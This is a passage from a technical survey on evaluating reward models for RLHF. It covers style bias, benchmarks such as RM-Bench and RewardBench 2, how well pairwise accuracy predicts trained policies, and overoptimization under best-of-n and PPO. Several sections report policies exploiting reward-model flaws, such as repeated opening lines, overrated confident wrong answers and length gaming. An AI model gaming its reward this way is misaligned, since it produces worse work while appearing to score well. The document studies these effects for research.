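One result in *RIGHTDIFF* comes from changing the answers instead of reading the reasons. Training on verdicts alone raised accuracy on the original RewardBench from 84.2% to 85.4%, but lowered it from 73.5% to 71.8% on RM-Bench, where wrong answers often have the fuller style. When the model was also trained on reasons, it scored 86.1% on RewardBench and 76.1% on RM-Bench. This fits the idea that training on verdicts alone encourages the model to use surface features, although the 1.7-point fall is small.

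### Why the number of possible labels matters

How often correct answers come with bad reasoning can depend on the task. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro check models' solutions to 500 mathematics problems against reference solutions, and found that correct answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare. They then had models choose the better of two answers from HelpSteer3 and compared the models' critiques with human ones. On this task, many correct verdicts came with flawed critiques: 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-7B.

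They explain the difference by the number of possible answers. A mathematics problem may have thousands of plausible final answers, so faulty reasoning rarely ends in the right one. A choice between two responses has only two outcomes, so a random guess is right half the time.

A simple calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose a model reasons soundly on a share s of questions and then always gives the right label, and otherwise guesses among k equally likely labels. The share of its correct labels that come from guessing is

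(1 − s) / (1 − s + k·s)

When s = 60% and there are two possible labels, a quarter of the correct labels are guesses. The share falls to 18% with three labels, 12% with five, and less than 0.1% with 1,000. Most of Liao and colleagues' tasks have between two and five labels, so a correct label is much weaker evidence of a sound rationale there than on an open-ended mathematics problem. For this reason, developers who train policies on mathematics often discard multiple-choice questions or rewrite them without the options.

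The same change can't help a generative reward model that compares two answers, because its verdict is still "first" or "second" even when the question is an open-ended mathematics problem.

Guessing doesn't explain all of the correct verdicts, though. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave both a correct verdict and correct reasons on 30.6% of pairs. If wrong verdicts almost always come with wrong reasons, as Wang and colleagues found, its reasons were wrong on the remaining 69.4%. Yet its verdict was right on 64% of those pairs, more than the 50% expected from guessing. The figure for Qwen3-14B is 53%. RRM-32B may have used something that often goes with the better answer, such as length or layout, or its written reasons may have left out what decided the verdict.

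These figures also contain measurement error. Wang and colleagues tested their ways of grading critiques on 49 hand-labeled examples. Asking Gemini 2.5 Pro whether a critique was sound gave the right result for 73% of the examples. Comparing the critique's main points with those of a human critique raised this to 92%. With errors on 8% of critiques, a model's true rate of flawed critiques could differ from the reported rate by several points, but this is unlikely to remove the contrast with mathematics.

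### Changing the wording and format

If a change preserves the meaning of both answers, the ranking should stay the same. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 such changes to pairs from RewardBench, including paraphrases, typing errors and extra quotation marks. They tested seven scalar reward models and three generative ones that scored highly on the original pairs.

In the mathematics pairs, every correct solution put its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every wrong one put it under a heading marked "Answer". When the researchers swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. The mathematics was the same, so at least 22 points of the original accuracy depended on the format. The correct solutions also tended to be shorter, so the remaining 73% may not come entirely from checking the mathematics.

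For code, one change added the comment "bad" after every line of the correct program and "good" after every line of the wrong one, which doesn't affect what either program does. In many cases, the more adversarial changes of this kind pushed accuracy below chance. The scalar reward model that did best on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

Paraphrasing reduced accuracy less than the other changes did. For a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained, the loss was about 5 points on ordinary chat and on reasoning, 7 on harder chat and 12 on safety. The average loss from the other changes ranged from 9 to 22 points. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked only a small number by hand, so some may have changed the meaning. That risk is serious for pairs in which a single word makes an answer wrong.

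They then tried to make the reward model less sensitive by adding a penalty to its training loss:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

Here s is the human rating and ỹ is a paraphrase of the answer y. The second term grows when the answer and its paraphrase get different scores, and α sets the term's weight. On ordinary chat, the penalty cut the average drop in accuracy from 15.3 to 7.9 points, even though most of the alterations were not paraphrases. Accuracy on the altered pairs rose from 78.3% to 82.6%, but accuracy on the original pairs fell from 93.6% to 90.5%. On safety, the new model was less accurate on both the original and the altered pairs.

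Stability is therefore not enough to measure quality. A reward model that gives every answer the same score is perfectly stable but can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Testers need to report accuracy before and after each change, and the share of pairs on which the verdict reversed.

### How much style still matters

RM-Bench groups its nine combinations of style into three scores. The "easy" score covers comparisons where the correct answer has the fuller style, the "normal" score covers comparisons where the styles match, and the "hard" score covers comparisons where the wrong answer has the fuller style. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports much better results for a newer family of models than RM-Bench reported at its launch in 2024.

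| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (2024) | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

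The first model and the last two use the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, so size can't explain the improvement. The difference between easy and hard comparisons fell from 42 points to 4. A model that is better at detecting errors will also do better on the hard comparisons, so the smaller difference doesn't by itself show that the newest model has less style bias.

A rough calculation can separate the two effects. Suppose the score margins follow a bell curve. The error in the wrong answer shifts the average margin by d standard deviations in favour of the correct answer, and a fuller style shifts it by b standard deviations in favour of whichever answer has it. Normal accuracy is then Φ(d) and hard accuracy is Φ(d − b), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.

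The 2024 Skywork model's scores give d = 0.67 for correctness and b = 0.75 for style, so style had slightly more influence. For the newest model, d = 1.87 and b = 0.35. Hard accuracy would have risen from 47% to about 62% if only the style effect had shrunk, and to about 87% if only error detection had improved. Most of the progress on the hard comparisons therefore seems to come from better error detection. The calculation is approximate and overestimates the easy scores by 1 to 3 points.

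Some of what Liu and colleagues count as style may also be content. The concise answers are summaries, so they leave out explanation that a reader might reasonably value. Comparing detailed answers with and without Markdown avoids this problem, because only the formatting differs.

The base model also makes a large difference. Two V2 models with eight billion parameters share a training pipeline, but the one built on Llama scores 16 points higher on the hard comparisons than the one built on Qwen. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests five reward models, including these two and the 0.6B version, to see how biases vary with the underlying language model. The test questions have known answers, so the researchers can relate each bias to accuracy on the task.

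New reward models don't necessarily show this improvement. *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026), a paper on removing biases, reports results for a baseline Gemma 2 9B model trained on an older Skywork preference dataset. The baseline scored 87.6% on the easy comparisons, 70.6% on the normal ones and 42.4% on the hard ones, much like the reward models of 2024.

High scores on restyled answers don't guarantee good judgement elsewhere. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 86.5% on the hard comparisons but came last in Luo and colleagues' test of pairs on which reward models disagree. RM-Bench had also been public for about nine months when the V2 models came out, so developers could have used its scores to choose between training methods. To check whether a reward model favours a particular style, a tester can restyle some new pairs, including in styles that RM-Bench leaves out, such as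 a confident tone or a long list of caveats.

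## How well accuracy has predicted the trained policy

A developer choosing between reward models needs to know whether the more accurate one will also lead to a better policy. To test this, researchers use each of several reward models to improve the same starting policy with the same settings, then compare the results. They use either best-of-n sampling, which only selects among the policy's answers, or reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's weights and so can shift it towards answers it almost never wrote before. Training a policy for every reward model takes a lot of compute, so most of the training comparisons involve fewer than 20 reward models.

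### Ten reward models with known differences

The comparison needs a reference reward to measure how good each policy is. People can't rate every answer in such an experiment, so in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen and colleagues used reward models for the reference as well. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct ten times on the same preference data, flipping a different share of the labels each time. Two training sets with 5% and 15% of the labels flipped, for example, would disagree on 10% of the pairs. They then used each of the ten models in turn as the reference and treated the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 combinations.

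Accuracy here is the share of RewardBench pairs that the imperfect model ranks the same way as the reference. For the policies, the researchers calculated

share of the gain kept = (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀))

where J is the average reference reward, π₀ the starting policy, π the policy optimised with the imperfect model, and π* the policy optimised with the reference itself. Suppose the starting policy earns 1.0, training on the reference raises this to 3.0, and training on the imperfect model raises it to 2.5. The policy has kept 75% of the possible gain, and the missing 25% is its policy regret.

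| Measure | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.752 | 0.640 |
| Kendall rank correlation | 0.656 | 0.465 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.633 | 0.517 |

The last row shows how well a developer would do by always choosing the most accurate reward model. The reciprocal rank is 1 if the policy trained with that model comes first among the nine, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on. A random choice would average 0.31, so accuracy clearly helps, but 0.517 is about what the developer would get if the chosen policy always came second.

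Some of the conditions favoured accuracy as a predictor. The ten reward models shared a base model and differed only in label noise, and the researchers used the same 2,733 prompts to measure accuracy and to optimise the policies. Public reward models differ in many other ways, so their accuracy may predict the trained policy less well. However, the researchers ran PPO without a KL penalty, which leaves more room for overoptimization than many developers would allow.

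Wen and colleagues also worked out what to expect if random noise were the only flaw in a reward model. They assume that the score is the reference reward plus independent noise, and that both follow bell curves. They solve the resulting equations numerically, but the equations reduce to a short formula:

real share of each extra point of score = cos²(180° × (1 − accuracy))

At 60% accuracy, an answer that the reward model scores one point higher has a reference reward only 0.1 points higher on average. The difference is 0.5 points at 75% accuracy and 0.9 at 90%. Under these assumptions, stronger optimisation never lowers the reference reward, although much of the apparent gain may not be real.

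The experiments didn't always follow this pattern. When the reference was the model trained on unflipped labels, the reference reward hardly fell as best-of-n chose from more answers. When the reference was the model trained with 15% of labels flipped, it fell noticeably for nearly all the imperfect models, including some about as accurate as those in the first case. Accuracy measures how often a reward model is wrong, but it doesn't distinguish random noise from errors that lead a policy towards bad answers.

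### Choosing answers and training a policy

RewardBench 2 provides a larger test with public reward models. Malik and colleagues used Tülu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to generate 16 answers to each question from seven benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, code and general knowledge. Each of 113 reward models then picked the answer it scored highest for each question. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the average benchmark results of their picks. Scores in the Factuality domain were the best single predictor, and mathematics scores predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well.

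The researchers then used 17 reward models to train the same starting policy with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before training, and a version trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) averaged 60.3. Without using a reward score, DPO adjusts the policy to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely than the rejected one.

Reward models with low RewardBench 2 scores produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the DPO version. That is a wide range on a test where random choice gets about 25%. Part of the reason may be that the researchers tried various training settings and reported results from the best checkpoint, a version of the policy saved during training. This hides any damage a reward model would have done if training had continued.

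The 49.8–68.5 range covers only reward models that matched the training setup. Policies did much worse when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or was trained on different prompts from those in the PPO run. The base model mattered most, and some of the reward models with the highest RewardBench 2 scores failed to improve the policy. The mismatched models were still closely related. Tülu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from Llama 3.1 8B, and all 17 reward models tokenized text the same way as the policy. A weaker KL penalty did not remove the gap.

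This problem doesn't seem to affect best-of-n sampling, since the 113 reward models had many different base models and their scores still predicted the results well. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers who plan to use PPO to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model, instead of using the published reward model directly. They say a good score is necessary but not sufficient for successful training.

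Developers can also measure overoptimization directly. In their comparison of 16 test designs, Kim and colleagues fitted one curve, f, to the true accuracy of a reward model's picks from up to 1,024 answers and another, g, to its own scores for them, and calculated

γ = (area between f and g) / (area under f)

The horizontal axis is the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,024. A γ of zero means the reward model's scores rise exactly in line with true accuracy.

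Reward models with a lower γ also produced better policies under PPO, with an r² above 0.7, while scores on existing benchmarks predicted the same results poorly. Measuring γ takes a lot of computation, because it requires scoring over 500,000 answers for each reward model. A well-designed accuracy test takes much less and can predict γ well.

### Human votes on nine trained policies

Frick and colleagues judged policies by human votes, whereas all of the results above rely on benchmarks or reward models. They selected nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and collected 16 answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they paired the answer a reward model scored highest, as the preferred one, with a lower-scored answer, as the rejected one. They used DPO to train nine copies of Llama, one on each reward model's pairs, and put the copies on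 Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Users cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

The table shows the published scores. The two accuracy columns come from PPE's pairs of correct and incorrect answers. The starting model had an Arena score of 1178, and the margins of error are about ±10 points.

| Reward model | Accuracy, all five benchmarks | Accuracy, mathematics | Arena score of the policy |
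|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 79% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 71% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 73% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 68% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 71% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 70% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 63% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 70% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 65% | 1172 |

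Average accuracy correlated with Arena score at about 0.6, but at only about 0.3 without Athene-RM-70B. Accuracy on mathematics alone was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.75 with that model included and 0.6 without it. The best predictor was accuracy on a separate set of pairs with human preference labels, at 0.77. That makes sense, because the final evaluation also measured human preference. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with Arena votes.

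These results support using accuracy as a guide, but the estimates are imprecise. With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared dozens of combinations of measure and prompt category, and the highest of many correlations tends to be lower in a new experiment. The negative result for RewardBench is just as uncertain, and the researchers chose only models with high RewardBench scores, which left little variation in those scores.

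The setup also favoured accuracy as a predictor. The human preference test, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena. The reward models also only had to rank answers from the starting policy, because the researchers generated all the answers before training. A policy trained with PPO keeps producing new kinds of answers, some of which the reward model may score too high. Frick and colleagues note that PPO may therefore require different qualities in a reward model.

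### Which pairs predict the policy best

Two tests can rank the same reward models differently, so a weak correlation between accuracy and the trained policy's performance may be due to the test. Wen and colleagues examined this by varying the answers, the prompts and the number of answers per prompt.

To study the answers, they ranked several answers to each prompt by the reference reward and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy on pairs of a middle-ranked and a low-ranked answer was the best predictor of best-of-n results. For PPO, pairs of a high-ranked and a middle-ranked answer worked better. PPO changes the policy more than best-of-n does, so late in training the reward model mostly has to distinguish good answers from slightly worse ones. A test built from obvious mistakes, such as Liao and colleagues' STS-B pairs, contains few such comparisons.

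Which model wrote the answers mattered less. For best-of-n, pairs written by the starting policy gave a Spearman correlation of 0.64, and pairs by three other models gave 0.68 to 0.70. For PPO, the starting policy's pairs gave 0.65 and the others gave 0.53 to 0.60. The PPO result slightly favours the policy's own answers, but each figure has an uncertainty of about 0.04. The policy also wrote these answers before training, so they don't show how the reward model scores answers from later stages.

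Matching the prompts helped in some cases. The table shows how well accuracy on mathematics or code pairs predicted the policy's results in each area.

| Results on | Accuracy measured on | Correlation, best-of-n | Correlation, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics | Code | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Code | Code | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Code | Mathematics | 0.46 | 0.37 |

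Accuracy in the same area was a much better predictor for best-of-n. This was also true for code under PPO, but neither test predicted much for mathematics. Wen and colleagues suggest that training on one kind of prompt affects the policy's answers to others. In best-of-n, each prompt is independent. Rewording the test prompts had little effect on the best-of-n correlation, but the PPO correlation fell steadily as they reworded more prompts.

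Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. The gains were small, but the results varied less between samples. Expected calibration error, which measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy, was a weak predictor, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06.

Whether extra answers per prompt are worthwhile depends on how testers label them. With a fixed total number of answers, the advantage of adding answers per prompt over adding prompts shrank as the test grew. With a fixed number of annotator comparisons, the benefit faded quickly for best-of-n, and there was no clear benefit for PPO. A tester with an answer key checks each answer once and can then form every pair without more labeling, so the results for a fixed number of answers are more relevant to tests of correctness.

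The scoring rule also affects how well accuracy predicts results. Kim and colleagues compared a strict rule, which requires a correct answer to beat every wrong one, with the average over all pairs. The strict rule better predicted overoptimization and best-of-n results, while the average better predicted PPO results. Best-of-n uses only the top-scoring answer, so one overrated wrong answer can spoil the result. PPO learns from many answers, including ones that don't score highest.

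They also found that the test designs that best predicted overoptimization were not the best at predicting PPO results. The design that best predicted PPO results had an r² above 0.83, while one that predicted overoptimization almost perfectly had an r² of 0.74 for PPO. They take this as a warning against designing tests to match a single measure. The warning is reasonable, but with only 14 reward models, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

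The same researchers tried their test on code and safety with nine reward models and best-of-16 sampling. It predicted the code results better than RewardBench and RM-Bench did. On safety, RM-Bench scores had a strong negative correlation with the results. Their test's rank correlation was above 0.6, but its r² was not statistically significant. GPT-4o mini judged whether the policy had refused, which adds another source of error to the safety results.

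When Frick and colleagues scored each reward model by its worst prompt category instead of its average, the correlation with human votes rose from 0.77 to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area, even if the reward model is strong elsewhere. The increase is tiny for a sample of nine models, but they saw the same tendency with nearly all their other measures.

### When the more accurate judge trained the worse policy

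Some researchers have found exceptions, in which a less accurate reward model trained a better policy. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report that moderately accurate reward models trained better language models than highly accurate ones did in their question-answering experiments. Two papers from 2026 report reversals with the newer kinds of judge that developers use when there is no answer key.

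In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained policies to answer science questions. Each question has a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. For a question about how stars release energy, one criterion is that the answer explains that fusion converts mass into energy. A judge model estimates how likely the answer is to meet each criterion, and the weighted average of these probabilities is the reward.

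Four of the judges were probes, which feed the internal state of a frozen language model to a small classifier, trained here on GPT-4o's verdicts. The researchers also used a generative judge that wrote a yes-or-no verdict for each criterion. They measured how well every judge matched GPT-4o on a fixed set of answers, then used each judge to train the same four-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. GPT-4o scored the trained policies on 100 new questions. The starting policy scored 0.232.

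| Judge | Score on the fixed test | Policy score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| Qwen3 4B, probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| Qwen3 8B, probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| Qwen3 8B, generative | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

The probe with the highest test score trained the worst policy. The generative judge scored far lower on the test than any probe, but its policy outscored those of three of the four probes. Most of the differences between policy scores are within the margin of error. The clearest difference is 0.137 points (± about 0.10), between the policies trained with the 1.7B and 8B probes. The margin accounts only for the choice of test questions. The researchers trained each policy once, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

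The test also uses macro-F1 instead of pairwise accuracy. Macro-F1 averages performance on criteria that the answers met and criteria they didn't. Xie and colleagues calculated a pairwise accuracy of 88.8% for the 1.7B probe, but they compared sizes by macro-F1. They also fitted new probes for the training runs, using 500 labeled answers instead of 2,400, so the judges they tested weren't exactly the same as the ones that trained the policies.

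The rewards near the end of training suggest why the 8B probe failed. In eight sampled groups of four answers, it gave almost every answer the maximum reward, with an average of 1.000 and a standard deviation of 0.0005 within a group. GPT-4o scored the policy only 0.506 on new questions. One of the policy's answers contained repeated fragments of chat formatting, and GPT-4o gave it zero. The 1.7B probe's rewards were also too high, averaging 0.911, but they still varied within a group.

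GRPO uses only the differences between rewards within a group, and the 8B probe's rewards barely differed. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* makes the related theoretical point that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy very slowly if its rewards vary too little. GRPO also usually divides by the standard deviation, which would magnify differences of 0.0005 that may be mostly noise.

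The fixed test couldn't reveal this problem because half its answers were reference answers and the other half came from a Qwen3 4B model that had not trained on these rewards. Even a milder change, adding answers from two other model families, lowered the 1.7B probe's score from 0.835 to 0.741.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov studied creative writing. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. This model agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They used it as the reference and trained smaller judges to match its choices. Some of these judges answered only "A" or "B", while others reasoned first.

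At every size, the judges that reasoned agreed with the reference more often than those that didn't on a fixed set of stories. The researchers then used both kinds of judge for online DPO, in which the policy writes two new stories for each prompt and the judge picks the better one. Throughout training, the reference compared the policies' stories, and these comparisons gave each policy an Elo rating. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

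The table shows the highest rating reached with an answer-only judge minus the highest reached with a reasoning judge. A positive number means the answer-only judge did better.

| Policy size | Judge size | Difference in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
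| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

Policies trained with the less accurate, answer-only judge did better than those trained with reasoning judges in seven of eight settings, and the interval for the difference excludes zero in five. The average difference was 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further after their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for those trained with the answer-only judge.

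The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so the result doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge worse for training. The answer-only judges learned by imitating the reference's verdicts, while the reasoning judges learned through reinforcement learning. The reference was also an answer-only Qwen3 model, so the answer-only judges may share its quirks. A policy that learned to exploit those quirks would earn a high rating without writing better stories. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only checkpoint began with the same line.

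The researchers had a second judge, a larger Qwen3 model, compare stories from the best checkpoints in two of the settings. It chose the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%), which is compatible with no difference or a modest advantage for either policy. This judge came from the same model family, and no people rated the stories.

They also saved a 4B reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version that agreed with the reference on 79.2% of pairs trained a better policy than a later version that agreed on 82.3%. Both versions reasoned and were trained in the same way, so a difference in format can't explain the result. But this is a single comparison, and the reference is still a learned model.

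Training the judge also helped in the same experiments. Off-the-shelf 4B judges were much less accurate than trained ones, and the policies trained with them peaked lower. For answer-only judges, the peak was 476 without training and 961 with it. For reasoning judges, the trained judge's advantage depended on when policy training stopped. Its policy reached 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the off-the-shelf judge's policy was at 542.

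### What the studies agree on and what varies

Most of the evidence supports using accuracy to reject weak reward models. More label noise led to worse policies in Wen and colleagues' experiment, and reward models that scored low on RewardBench 2 produced poor policies under PPO. There are exceptions, such as the generative judge that scored 0.609 on the rubric test. In the studies that compared best-of-n with PPO, existing accuracy tests predicted best-of-n results better. None of these studies supports choosing between two good reward models based on a difference of a few points in accuracy.

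The correlation tends to be weaker among reward models with similar accuracy. Across the 113 reward models in best-of-n, accuracy and policy quality have a correlation of 0.87. If the relationship is linear with constant scatter, the correlation would be about 0.66 among reward models with half that spread in accuracy, and 0.40 among those with a quarter of it. Developers usually choose from a short list of strong candidates, so the correlation among those candidates is likely to be well below the published one. In the PPO results on RewardBench 2, higher scores between 49.8 and 68.5 brought no visible improvement in the policy.

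The algorithm determines which of the reward model's mistakes matter. Best-of-n and DPO on stored answers only require the reward model to rank answers that the starting policy already writes. PPO, GRPO and online DPO generate new answers during training, and the reversals in the rubric and story experiments both occurred in this setting. The length of training also matters. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint and found little difference between decent reward models, but the ranking of the story-writing policies could change after their peak.

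The task affects how both the reward model and the trained policy can be judged. In mathematics, an answer key can check both. In the rubric and story experiments, learned models set the standard for both, so a measured gain may partly reflect those models' preferences. Human votes avoid that problem in open-ended chat, but voters favor other qualities besides correctness. On the tasks Liao and colleagues used, which had answer keys, an average gain of 11 points in reward model accuracy came with a gain of less than one point in policy score.

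## Why an accurate reward model can train a bad policy

Pairwise accuracy gives equal weight to every pair in a fixed test set. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning favour the highest-scoring answers, including kinds of answer missing from that set, so a few rare scoring errors can make a policy worse. A policy can also learn very slowly because the scores are too close together, or get more final answers right while its reasoning gets worse.

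### Selection finds rare errors

Suppose half of a policy's answers to a question are wrong. The reward model scores correct answers above wrong ones, except that 1% of the wrong answers, perhaps those with an unusually confident tone, outscore every other answer, right or wrong. Its pairwise accuracy is 99%. But these overrated answers make up 0.5% of the policy's answers, and best-of-n picks one whenever its sample of n answers includes any, which happens with probability 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

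| Answers sampled (n) | Picks an overrated wrong answer | Picks a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 50% |
| 4 | 2% | 92% |
| 16 | 8% | 92% |
| 64 | 27% | 73% |
| 256 | 72% | 28% |
| 1,024 | 99% | 1% |

The share of correct picks peaks at about 96% with seven answers. With more answers, that share falls, while the average score of the picks keeps rising.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a general formula. Rank a policy's possible answers by score, from u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average reference reward of the answers at rank u. Then

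average reference reward of the pick = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du

The weight n · uⁿ⁻¹ shifts towards the top-ranked answers as n grows. At n = 64, almost half of it lies above the 99th percentile. A flaw that affects only the top fraction δ of answers has little effect until n approaches 1/δ, which is 200 in the example.

Only some kinds of reward model error make best-of-n pick worse answers as it samples more of them. If the errors are independent of an answer's quality and follow a bell curve, as in Wen and colleagues' calculation, sampling more answers never hurts on average. If extreme errors are much more common than a bell curve allows, a very high score is almost no evidence of quality, and the chosen answers eventually become no better than random ones. They can become worse than random if the errors follow a bell curve but are larger for bad answers. In one simulation of this last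 kind, best-of-n declined even though the reward model ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the scores of correct and wrong answers as two separate bell curves, with means μ₊ and μ₋ and standard deviations σ₊ and σ₋. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the wider spread, best-of-n first improves and then gets worse. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

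n* = exp( (μ₊ − μ₋)² / (2(σ₋ − σ₊)²) )

Suppose the means differ by 2 and the wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5. If the correct answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.0, pairwise accuracy is 87% and n* is about 3,000. If their standard deviation is 0.8 instead, accuracy rises to 88% but n* falls to about 59. The slightly more accurate reward model therefore starts to fail at an n about fifty times smaller.

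Yano and colleagues also used reward models that rank highly on RewardBench 2 to score real answers. They scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a wrong answer that scored at the 99.8th percentile. It was long and full of mathematical steps, but it did not reach the correct result or follow the required format.

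Such failures seem to be uncommon at moderate n. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on the five benchmarks in PPE. The top-scoring eighth of answers was correct less often than the policy's average answer in only six of the 65 combinations, all on coding. With one of these reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, the share of correct picks peaked at n = 2 and fell by 5.9 points by n = 32. With three others, picking the best of 32 was 7.6 to 17.1 points worse than taking a random answer.

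Ordinary ranking accuracy also predicted well where a limit on n would help, with an AUC of 0.972 compared with 0.983 for a statistic designed for the purpose, so low accuracy is a useful warning. But each prompt had only 32 answers, too few to reveal very rare errors. An overrated answer ten times rarer than the one in the example would appear in under 2% of samples of 32 and in 40% of samples of 1,024. Gui and colleagues also tested four reward models on mathematics problems with 256 answers each, and found no reliable decline when the models received the question and answer in the usual format.

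### Overoptimization during training

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with six billion parameters as the reference and labelled 100,000 comparisons with it. They trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, then optimised policies against the smaller models using best-of-n or PPO. They measured how the reference reward changes as a policy moves further from its starting point, and connected the result to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

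With both methods, the reference reward rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that these formulas fit the gain in reference reward:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects the early benefit of optimisation and β reflects how quickly errors in the reward model reduce that benefit. Under the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

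Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training comparisons also helped. Weak evidence suggested that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well. A test on fixed pairs may therefore help compare reward models, but it doesn't show when the reference reward will start to fall.

Gao and colleagues argue that the fall comes mainly from policies producing answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, and that simple random noise can't explain it. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. A policy can then keep lengthening its answers after the extra text has stopped being useful.

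More data of the same kind doesn't necessarily solve this problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers a reward model that can't represent human preferences exactly. Training fits the model as closely as possible to preferences between the starting policy's answers. Once the policy's answers change, different parameters would fit better, but training on even unlimited comparisons from the starting policy wouldn't find them.

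Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that low error on the training data does not guarantee low policy regret. For example, if a reward model overrates 0.5% of the starting policy's answers by 1 and makes no other errors, its average error on that policy's answers is only 0.005, but its average error is 1 for a policy that writes only the overrated answers. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a limit on the damage that depends on the reward model's error on its training data and on a factor that grows as the policy moves away from that data.

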